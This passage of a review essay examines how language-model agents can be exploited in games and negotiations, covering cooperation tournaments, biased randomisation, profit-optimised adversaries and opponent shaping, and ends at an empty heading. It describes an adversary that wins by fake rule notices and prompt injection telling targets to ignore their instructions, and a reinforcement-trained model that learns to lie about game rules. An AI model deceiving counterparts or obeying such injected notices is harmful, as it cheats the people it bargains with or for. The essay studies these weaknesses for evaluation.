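In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) made the ending uncertain. After each round, a match ended with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent, so matches lasted about ten, four or 1.3 rounds on average. The tournaments had five phases and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of them, two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models made up a population of 24, and every agent played every other. Strategies gained copies in the next phase if they scored above average and lost copies if they scored below it.

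These probabilities determine whether cooperation can be worthwhile. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, the harshest possible punishment, and each round is the last with probability *p*. Steady cooperation earns an average of 3/*p* points. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p* in total. Cooperation is better only if *p* is below one-half. When *p* is 25 percent, cooperation earns 12 points and defection earns 8. When *p* is 75 percent, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 5.33.

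Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this logic. It cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when the ending probability was 10 percent, in 77 percent when it was 25 percent and in only 2 percent when it was 75 percent. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the ending probability was 75 percent, in 96 percent of its moves compared with about 87 percent in both of the longer games. In that tournament it died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16.

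GPT-4o mini responded to what its opponents did, but it made the mistake of cooperating at the start of very short games. It never defected first in 194 moves, but it retaliated in five of the six cases where a match continued after the opponent had exploited it. Most matches ended before it could retaliate. The two models' average scores over the whole tournament were close, at 2.21 per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, but they understate the loss because Gemini's average includes the last two phases, in which almost every remaining player was a defector and earned 1 point per move. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected the sizes of the final populations.

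Another tournament tested how readily models forgive. It put four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku together with a random player and a program that inferred its opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each model cooperated after every possible outcome of the previous round. From these rates it is possible to estimate what a constant defector would earn. If *f* is the chance that a model cooperates right after the other side has exploited it, and *m* is the chance that it cooperates after both sides defected, its long-run rate of cooperation with a constant defector is

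x = m / (1 − f + m)

The defector then averages 1 + 4*x* points per round and the model 1 − *x*.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after both defected | Long-run cooperation with a defector | Defector's points per round | Model's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 51% | 3.06 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 24% | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 14% | 1.57 | 0.86 |

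A constant defector would earn slightly more against Claude 3 Haiku than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, while Claude's score would fall from 3 points to about half a point. Against the other two models, constant defection would earn less than cooperation, so it would be closer to sabotage than to exploitation. The estimate assumes that the models react only to the previous round. But they saw the history of the match, so they might well have cooperated less with a player who never cooperated.

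Claude's forgiveness did it no harm in the tournament itself. It grew from four copies to five, while the less forgiving GPT-4o mini shrank to three. No agent in that population defected constantly, so this kind of weakness was unlikely to show up.

Unforgiving strategies also did well in some of these tournaments. Grim trigger grew from two copies to five when matches were long and the language models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a single defection against it could ruin the rest of a match for both players. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which occasionally tried defecting, averaged only 21.9 points per match against grim trigger, while steady cooperation would have earned about 29 in a match of average length.

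### Failing to be random

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, safe play means being unpredictable. If a player overuses one option, the counterpart's best response is to play whatever beats it, so the player's loss can be calculated exactly.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked language models to choose heads or tails with equal probability, in ten batches of 100 separate requests. They measured how far the share of heads in each batch was from 50 percent. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, a counterpart who knows which side the model favours gains an average of twice that distance per round. A player who shows heads 60 percent of the time, for example, loses an average of 0.2 per round.

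| Source of the choices | Average distance from 50% | Implied loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 points | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 points | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, starting from a random string | 8.2 points | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, starting from a random string | 6.4 points | 0.13 |
| Fair coin | about 4 points | about 0.08 |

Even a fair coin typically lands about 4 points away from 50 percent in a batch of this size, but nobody can predict the direction, so its true loss is zero. The models' implied losses also include some of this noise.

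The bias was larger with three options. When DeepSeek-V3 had to choose evenly between rock, paper and scissors, about a third of its answers would have had to change to make the mix even. An opponent playing the best response would win between 0.34 and 0.67 points per game, depending on which moves the model overuses. If it overused one move and neglected the other two equally, the opponent would win 0.50.

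Uneven mixtures were harder still. When asked to choose one side of a coin with 30 percent probability and the other with 70 percent, GPT-4o chose the likelier side in all 1,000 requests. Many games require such mixtures. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for example, uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. In the game that Foster used, Column should play Left one time in eight. A Column player that never plays Left can expect Row to switch to Bottom, which cuts Column's income from 15 dollars to 10.

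The random string in the table is Misaki and Akiba's remedy. The model first writes a string of arbitrary characters and then derives its choice from it, for instance by summing the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division by three. Because the choice depends on the whole string, a preference for the word "rock" affects it less.

They also tested this method against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, in matches of 100 games with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The programs saw the full history of both players' moves, while the model saw none of it. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero. It scored lower when the prompt only asked for equilibrium play, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely. Since the model had no memory, its moves could not follow a sequence, so the programs must have profited mainly from its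 uneven use of the three moves.

But a player who chooses moves perfectly at random can't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. *Position* (2024), a paper on tests of whether language models understand other minds, describes open models that faced an opponent who played rock 100 times in a row. The models used the three moves about equally, which made them hard to exploit but earned nothing on average. Always playing paper would have won every game and, at 1 point per win, earned about 100 points more.

 

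Newer models can both detect patterns and avoid forming obvious ones. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. With these payoffs, the equilibrium is still to play each move with equal probability. Some programs followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's past moves and played to beat the move they predicted. Each model played every program 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 411 people who had faced the same programs.

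Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and worked out the simple rules sooner. The two hardest adaptive programs held people and the open model GPT-OSS-120B below the one-third win rate that random play guarantees, so these players were predictable enough to exploit. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won slightly more than a third of their games against the same two programs.

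GPT-OSS-120B also got worse as the games went on, even against the simple programs. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long history. Fontana and colleagues offer the same explanation, among others, for Llama 2's return to cooperation. The stronger models' results are encouraging, but the adaptive programs look only for regularities that their designers chose in advance, and none of them had trained against the model it was playing.

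## Counterparts optimised against one agent

In the Go attack, researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method since used on language-model agents. Training selects tactics only by their payoff to the adversary, so it can reveal weaknesses that someone scripting an opponent would not have thought of.

In a negotiation, unlike in Go, an adversary may also earn more by finding trades that help both sides, so its winnings reveal little about exploitation unless we also know how the target's changed. Unlike KataGo, most of the targets are general-purpose models with no special training in the game, so they may still make many easy mistakes.

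The simplest adversary of this kind exchanges no messages. In the variant of matching pennies described earlier, Foster used half of each model's choices to find the move that earned the opponent more, then tested that move on the other half. The opponent earned 16 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 22 to 26 percent more against four other recent models and 56 percent more against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. For comparison, a Row player who always picks Top in the 80-dollar version raises Column's income by a third. The gains were much smaller when the models could use a randomizer, which suggests the opponent was profiting from predictable choices.

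### A search for profitable instructions

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues let the adversary talk. The adversary was always GPT-5.2, and its parameters never changed. The search altered only the instructions that told it how to deal with the target:

1. Start from ordinary instructions, which explain the game and tell the player to maximize its own payoff.
2. Write three variants of each set of instructions.
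3. Play each variant against the frozen target for several games and average the adversary's surplus.
4. Keep the four variants with the highest averages.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been five rounds, then take the best variant.

With four survivors and three variants of each, five rounds produce at most 60 sets of instructions per target and game. This search is far smaller than the one used in the attack on KataGo.

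The targets were GPT-5.2 itself and five models with downloadable weights. Wang and colleagues had each target play 20 games against the finished adversary and 20 against GPT-5.2 under its original instructions. They excluded games in which a player's output broke the required format.

The players could exchange messages in all four games, for at most ten turns. In the ultimatum game, they have 100 to split and costs of 30 each. In the auction, both bidders value the item at 30 and submit one secret bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the trade, the adversary wants to rent a graphics processor for a day, which is worth 80 to the adversary and costs the target 40. In the shared project, each player secretly commits money. If the commitments total at least 100, the project goes ahead and each player receives a benefit worth 70. If not, both get their money back.

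### What the targets gave up

Before the search, the adversary earned 20 to 22 from every target in the ultimatum game, close to an even split of the joint surplus of 40. These are the averages afterwards:

| Target | Adversary's surplus before search | After search | Gain | Target's surplus after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 |
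| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 |

The adversary must receive 95 of the 100 to earn a surplus of 65, which leaves GPT-OSS-120B with 5, less than it would have got by refusing. The reported confidence interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, so the model seems to have made this dominated choice in all 20 games.

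The paper labels these as intervals for the gain, but they fit the adversary's final surplus. For GPT-5.2, the interval of 25.28 to 52.92 is centred on the final surplus of 39.10 and excludes the gain of 18.85. If the results before the search varied little, the interval for the gain would be about 5 to 33. The effect is still clear, but its size is much less certain for GPT-5.2 than for the other targets.

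GPT-5.2 was the most resistant target in the sense that it walked away most often, but when it did accept a deal, it lost far more than Kimi-K2 usually did. A deal produces a joint surplus of 40, and for each of the other five targets the two players' averages add up to 40. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, which implies that it made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and refused in the other seven. In those 13 deals, the adversary averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. An adversary's average below 40 is therefore not enough to show that the target avoided dominated choices.

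The adversary's average surplus also rose against every target in the other three games:

| Target | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 to 29.15 | 29.10 to 60.26 | 14.50 to 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 to 20.49 | 25.65 to 48.75 | 21.00 to 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 to 24.05 | 24.55 to 48.50 | 17.25 to 39.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 to 27.60 | 24.80 to 45.25 | 16.00 to 37.75 |
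| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 to 27.35 | 19.68 to 40.50 | 19.75 to 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 to 16.80 | 17.85 to 36.75 | 16.50 to 31.30 |

In the trade, an adversary's surplus above 40 means that the target rented out the processor for less than its cost. Five of the six targets did so on average, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted an average of about 20 for a rental that cost it 40. In the shared project, the adversary earned 70 from GPT-OSS-120B by contributing nothing, so the target paid at least 100 for a benefit worth 70. In the auction, the adversary earned 29.15 against the same model, which means it paid less than a dollar on average for an item worth 30.

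A target's ranking against the finished adversaries in one game is a poor guide to its ranking in another. Kimi-K2, for example, resisted them relatively well in the ultimatum game and the shared project but let its rival win the auction for under 3 on average.

### Bargaining tactics or false notices

Wang and colleagues report that the adversary relied mainly on negotiation tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints, and did not depend on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the agent reads. Their examples only partly support this. They sorted the adversary's messages into 21 groups by wording, had a language model name the groups, and printed examples, but they do not give each group's size or average earnings. Some groups consist of ordinary bargaining that may have earned little, such as offers to split the money evenly.

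In 12 of the 21 groups, at least one example imitates an official notice or misstates the rules, the payoffs or the scoring of the test. The adversary claims, for instance, that the display swaps the two players' shares, that the system rejects any bid above 3, or that the evaluation rewards quick acceptance. In six of these examples, the adversary also tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions or pricing rules, which is prompt injection. All four examples in the paper's main text contain false notices. In the remaining groups, the adversary uses more familiar methods, including low opening offers, talk of a cheaper supplier and questions about the target's lowest price.

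The paper does not print the winning instructions for each target, but the amounts demanded give a rough, indirect idea of which messages earned the most. In the ultimatum game, the examples of ordinary bargaining ask for 50 or 76 of the 100, which would earn the adversary 20 or 46. The false notices ask for between 88 and 95, which would earn it 58 to 65. The adversary averaged more than 46 against four targets, and about 60 in its deals with GPT-5.2, so messages like the ordinary examples could not have produced those results. They could have produced the 42 it earned from Kimi-K2. In the trade, the ordinary examples include offers as low as 20, and a deal at that price would earn nearly as much as the adversary's largest average. The authors' claim is therefore plausible for the trade but doubtful for the ultimatum game.

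If a target accepts 5 out of 100 because it believes the other player's claim that the display is reversed, it thinks it is getting 95. This credulity is harder to excuse than believing a seller's stated cost, because a buyer cannot look up the seller's true cost, but the targets had the rules of the game in their own instructions. The other player also had an obvious reason to lie.

These failures share some features with the blind spots in Go. The targets bargained sensibly against the original GPT-5.2, and a person who knew the rules would have little reason to accept a certain loss. However, Wang and colleagues tested each finished adversary only against the target it was built for, not against another model or a careful negotiator. They also did not try a false notice written by hand. The search needed fewer than 61 variants to find such messages, so a person with some experience of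 prompt injection might well have written one on the first attempt. In that case, the search would have measured the weakness but would not have been needed to discover it.

### A small model that learned to misstate the rules

An adversary can also learn similar lies through reinforcement learning, which changes its parameters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called Trust-and-Split for this kind of training. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1.

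Each player sends one message, and then both secretly request a number of coins. If the requests add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. For example, requests of 10 and 5 would give them about 6.7 and 3.3 coins. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round, so a misled player can find out and respond.

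The players earn the most together if they tell the truth and let whoever has the winning hand take all the coins. One player then earns 100 and the other nothing, and over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, and their average falls to 27.5.

Lying is most harmful when the target holds the winning hand:

| Round in which the target holds the winning hand | Adversary's points | Target's points |
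|---|---|---|
| Adversary asks for no coins, target asks for ten | 0 | 100 |
| Both ask for ten | 5 | 50 |
| Target believes it has the losing hand and asks for none, adversary asks for ten | 10 | 0 |

A successful lie gains the adversary only 5 points more than an honest but greedy request, but it reduces the target's score by 50. Even an adversary that received every coin in every round would average 55, only 5 more than under honest cooperation, while the target's average would fall from 50 to zero. In a related test, Piche and colleagues paired greedy agents with agents trained to maximize the two players' combined earnings. The greedy agents earned 50.6 per round, hardly more than the 49.9 the cooperative agents earned with each other, but the cooperative agents' earnings fell to 17.5.

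To test a larger model, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, rewarding it only for its own points. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. From then on, Qwen's payoff rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The paper shows this as curves averaged over three training runs and gives no final scores.

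In one trick shown in the transcripts, when the smaller model held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the smaller model might claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, although almost anyone who has played rock-paper-scissors could have corrected the false premise. In one example, its reasoning covered arithmetic but not whether the other player might be deceiving it.

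The lie seems to be an adaptation to this kind of opponent. When Piche and colleagues trained agents against copies of themselves, the agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. A lie helps only if it changes what the other player requests, so it gains nothing when both players ask for everything regardless of what they hear.

A second experiment used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the target. The adversary began to profit after about 150 training steps, and it again learned to misstate which hand wins. This suggests that the two models share a weakness, since adversaries trained separately against each learned the same kind of lie. The experiment did not test whether an attack transfers between models, because the researchers trained a new adversary. The run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly 300 dollars in GPT-5 nano access fees,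 so a small firm could afford an attack like this.

In some ways this resembles the Go attack more closely than the prompt search does, because a much smaller model beat a larger one by inducing a mistake that an ordinary person would avoid. The same training found no exploit against an agent that Piche and colleagues had trained with a method called Advantage Alignment, so the attack's success also depended on the target.

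But both targets ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not test whether more reasoning would have helped them detect the lie. The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single training run, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. Neither target is a leading model today. As with the false notices, nobody tried a simple script that announces "scissors beat rock" and asks for all the coins. If that worked, the failure would be ordinary credulity that training happened to uncover.

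### Buyers and sellers trained for profit

Some trained adversaries do not learn to lie. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a frozen copy of the same Qwen model as the seller, using products and prices from Amazon listings. When a deal is possible, the buyer's reward is the share of the surplus it captures. For example, a buyer with a budget of 100 who pays 70 for a bicycle that cost the seller 60 would score 30/40 = 0.75. No deal scores zero, and offering more than the budget scores −1.

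The researchers blocked any response in which the seller went below its cost. This rules out the dominated choices that Wang and colleagues were looking for, so the buyer could exploit the seller only by getting it to give up more of its surplus. These are the average rewards on products that the buyer had not seen in training:

| Buyer | Against the seller used in training | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
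| Same model before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The trained buyer reached a deal with its training opponent in 92 percent of cases where one was possible, and it captured 84 percent of the surplus in those deals. In one negotiation over a beauty product, the buyer's budget was 56 dollars. The untrained buyer opened at 50 and soon agreed to pay all 56. The trained buyer opened at 10, moved to 25 and then 30, said it could go no higher, and got the product for 30.

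GPT-5.4 conceded less as a seller than the opponent the buyer had trained against. The trained buyer closed only 75 percent of possible deals with it, and the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half. But the reward of GPT-5.4 as a buyer fell by slightly more than half, so the trained buyer kept its relative lead. This is evidence that the trained buyer wasn't just exploiting a narrow weakness in its training opponent. It seems to have learned to bargain hard, which works on many counterparts. The paper reports 0.41 both as the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals with GPT-5.4 and as its average reward, which counts failed deals as zero. These figures can't both be right, and if the reward is correct, the share must be about 0.54.

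Liu and colleagues attribute the later part of the buyer's improvement to persuasion. Early in training, the buyer's opening offers dropped so far that many sellers walked away. Later the offers fell again, but the deal rate held steady at around 90 percent and the conversations grew longer. Better arguments could explain this, but so could a buyer that had learned how long to hold out and when to raise its offer. Removing the messages but keeping the offers would help separate the two explanations.

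In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that language models can work out what a counterpart values but don't use that knowledge to get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the items were worth to the players, which explains why a low opening can work by itself. An adversary that learns from profit alone will soon learn to open low. The same tactic would have worked against GPT-4 in 2023, because it tended to split the difference.

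Sellers can also learn to propose terms in their first message. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, such as the price, delivery and service plan. The models trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. After training, the more aggressive of the two largest sellers named some terms in 99.7 percent of its first messages, up from 26 percent. If the buyer had accepted these openings unchanged, the seller would have scored about 0.76, where 0 is its worst possible contract and 1 is its best. The actual deals scored about 0.14 less.

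How much of the sellers' improvement came at the buyers' expense depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the model changes in each training step. At the lowest rate, the two largest sellers gained 0.063 and 0.078. In scenarios where a deal closed both before and after training, the buyers' losses equalled 88 and 93 percent of the sellers' gains, so little of the improvement came from better trades. At three times that rate, the buyers' losses were about half of the sellers' gains, and the combined payoff rose. Training on profit alone can therefore produce a seller that only bargains harder or one that also finds trades with a higher combined payoff.

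One of the smallest sellers, trained at ten times the lowest rate, showed signs of tuning to a particular kind of counterpart. Its overall score rose by 0.05, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same family as the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. The gap for other sellers of that size was 0.03 to 0.08. Its writing also deteriorated. Fragments of the code for its offers appeared in 92 percent of its messages, and more than half of the messages began with "I appreciate".

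An average over both buyers would have hidden most of this. The Go adversary tuned to KataGo also did much worse against other engines, but the difference here is far smaller. One model from each family is too few to show that family is the cause. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once. They also note that they did not test a scripted seller that names a fixed offer and waits, so it is unclear how much of the gain required learning.

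Tone can also be optimised. *EvoEmo* (2025) evolves rules for when a negotiator should switch emotions, keeping those that earn the most against a target model. The resulting buyers saved more money and reached deals more often than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion. Bianchi and colleagues' tests of the begging and insulting personas they wrote for GPT-4 may therefore understate the effect of emotional pressure, because each persona kept one manner throughout.

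### Steering a target that is still learning

The targets so far stayed fixed while the adversary improved, but an adversary can also exploit the way a target learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play repeated matrix games. The target updated its parameters after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff, and treated the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The adversary, called a shaper, updated only after five consecutive games, to maximise its total payoff across them. It could therefore learn to accept a lower payoff at first if this changed how the target played later.

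The shaper had no access to the target's parameters. It saw the moves in the previous round and a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. The target saw only the previous round. After training, each pair played 100 more games, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
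| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 points instead of the usual 5, and the other payoffs are the standard 3, 1 and 0. The averages imply that the target cooperated while the shaper defected in at least 96 percent of rounds. The target could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, as ordinary learners did against each other.

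The shaper reached this result by first cutting its own cooperation sharply, then holding it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and finally withdrawing almost all of it. In a single round, defecting always earns the target 1 point more than cooperating, so the target had no incentive to learn to cooperate unless the shaper's later moves rewarded it. The target was still cooperating at the end, when that reward had nearly disappeared.

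In matching pennies, the target showed heads and tails about equally often but still lost almost every round because its choices had become predictable, like those of a player who strictly alternates. Choosing at random would have raised its average payoff from −0.99 to zero.

The result in chicken is weaker evidence of exploitation. Each player either swerves or drives straight. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 3, and if neither does, both lose 5. Once the shaper always drives straight, swerving is the target's best response. Ordinary learners also ended up with one player swerving, but which one depended on chance. The shaper gained an advantage by making sure the target swerved, but this did not require the target to play badly.

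Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of moves within each game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players still ended up earning 1.00. They also varied how often the target cooperated before training, from about 25 to 75 percent. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in every case, although less cooperative targets took longer to shape.

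The targets were weak players. They used a very small model, chose each move as a single token without reasoning first, and remembered at most one round. A larger model with a full record of the game might notice that its cooperation no longer earned anything. The attack also requires the target to update its parameters from these games, which a deployed agent normally does not do during a negotiation. The attack could matter if a company regularly retrained its agents on their own past dealings, because a counterpart that met them often enough could then influence what they learned.

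## Error, unused knowledge or a different goal

An experiment can show that an agent earned less than it could have. For example, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a target agent that kept cooperating with a defector and earned less as a result. To conclude that someone exploited a mistake, we must also establish that the agent was trying to maximize its own payoff, had the information to do better, and was capable of playing a better strategy.

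Suppose the bicycle seller takes 62 dollars from a buyer who would have paid 100. The seller may have wanted the buyer to get a bargain, may have had no way to tell that this buyer would pay more, or may have known but been unable to use that knowledge to make a better counter-offer. A generous seller would hold out for more if the owner told it plainly to get the highest price, and an uninformed seller would do so if it learned the buyer's limit. A seller that can't bargain would still settle for 62 after being told both. The owner loses the same amount in all three cases, so even generosity is a fault in an agent that sells on someone else's behalf, though it is not an error of calculation.

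### What the agent was trying to do

A dominated choice is strong evidence of error only if the agent wanted the payoff for itself. In Wang, Politi and colleagues' ultimatum game, a target that accepts 5 of the 100 loses 25 points and the adversary gains 65. An agent that valued the adversary's points at more than 25/65, or about 38 percent, of its own would be right to accept. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent should cooperate with a defector if it values the other player's points at more than a quarter of its own. If it values them at more than two-thirds of its own, it should cooperate whatever the other player does.

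Generosity of this kind depends on what each player receives, so a change of wording should not affect it. Researchers could test for it by offering a target the same 5 points without the false notice about the rules. A generous target would accept again, but a target would refuse if it had accepted only because it believed the notice.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. They told four open models to maximize their own cumulative payoff. When the models answered without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round against copies of themselves. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to 52 percent for Llama and to 36 and 47 percent for the two Qwen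 models.

A generous agent would have cooperated under either pair of labels, and so would a selfish agent that understood that steady cooperation earns 3 points per round and mutual defection only 1. Much of the cooperation was therefore a reaction to the labels and did not come from a stable generous or selfish goal.

The three larger models were also less exploitable than they looked. When paired with the smaller Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects, each cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average. An agent that cared much about the other player's points would have kept cooperating.

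Stating the goal changes behaviour. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), an early test of GPT models, agents instructed to be altruistic or cooperative generally cooperated more than agents instructed to be selfish or competitive. Agents with neutral instructions behaved much like the cooperative group. An experiment that leaves the goal unstated may therefore mainly measure the model's default tendency to cooperate.

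The best evidence for a different goal comes from the last round of a game, when cooperation can no longer bring a reward. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leading models still cooperated more often than not in the final round, compared with 10 to 20 percent of people. The models' written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit throughout, and the authors conclude that these models treat cooperation as a goal in itself. But written reasoning does not always reliably show what determined a choice, and changing the labels would be a useful check here too.

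The instructions in an experiment can also conflict. Cosentino and colleagues told their negotiators to propose deals that maximized their own outcome, but also told them that "Making a deal is important!" and to seriously consider any offer that seemed reasonable. An agent that accepts a mediocre contract under these instructions is doing part of what the researchers asked, so its score alone can't show that it made a mistake. Comparing agents that have the same instructions but different information is more useful.

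### What the agent knew

Cosentino and colleagues made such a comparison by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had its own private weights for them. An agent scored 0 for the worst contract it could get and 1 for its ideal one. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers advised them to use the list as leverage and to offer just enough for the other side to accept. They ran 100 negotiations per condition:

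| Who had the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. Judging by the standard errors, the buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The safer conclusion is that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer and did not help the seller.

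The agents had understood the list. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its private reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, buyers with the list were right about the seller's main priorities more than 70 percent of the time. Sellers took longer to work out the buyer's priorities, but they were also much more accurate with the list than without it.

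The sellers then used what they knew to please the buyer. They moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining anything on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides had different preferences on terms such as the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not get a meaningfully higher price in return, and the final price depended mostly on the opening price.

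The advice to reach a deal was the same in every condition, so it can't by itself explain why the list of the buyer's wishes was useless to the seller. Uninformed hagglers also did better than informed ones in *Used Car Salesbots?*, so the result is not limited to car contracts. Including the buyer's wishes in the seller's prompt may draw its offers towards them. Giving the seller a false list would test this. If its offers moved towards the false wishes even after the buyer had contradicted them, the seller would be reacting to its prompt rather than reasoning about the buyer.

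Cosentino and colleagues relied on what the agents wrote. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also examined the models' internal activity. They used probes, which are simple statistical models that learn to predict a fact from that activity. If a probe can predict an opponent's habits, the information was present when the language model chose its move. The researchers looked for gaps between what a model had observed and what it believed, and between what it believed and what it did.

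The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in a poker game, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated matrix games with two actions. In the matrix games, the opponent chose between its actions with fixed probabilities. The models saw the payoffs and the full history, and were told that every player wanted to maximize its own points.

In four of five tasks, the probes gave more accurate estimates than the models did when asked directly. The probes' estimates got worse when the inference had more steps. The larger models' probes were right more than 75 percent of the time at matching the opponent to one of two described strategies, but less than 65 percent of the time when each strategy also depended on the type of round. The estimates also responded less well to new evidence as a game went on. By the tenth round of a matrix game, the correlation between the changes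 in belief and the changes that probability theory prescribes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The opponent's moves in the middle of a game were harder to read from Llama's internal activity than the opponent's first and most recent moves. Sobotka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an adversary could build trust early, defect in the middle rounds and cooperate again near the end.

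The gap between belief and action was larger. In about 95 percent of 1,000 matrix games, the best response to the belief the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play. That count includes very small gains, because the researchers compared the best response with the model's full mix of action probabilities, and any chance of picking the worse action lowers the average payoff. The size of the gap is more informative. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and a best response to the opponent's true odds scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. Acting on its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5.

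It is debatable whether Llama "knew" this. Estimating the opponent's odds takes little more than counting its moves, and a probe that saw only the raw history did almost as well, so the probe of Llama may have done some of the counting itself. But the gap also appeared when the researchers used the models' own stated estimates, so the models had enough information but did not act on it.

Llama gave up two-thirds of the available gain against opponents that chose their moves with the same probabilities every round and were not trying to exploit it. This is a general weakness in play, although an adversary could exploit it too. KataGo, by contrast, plays very well until someone builds a ring of stones.

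### What the agent could have done

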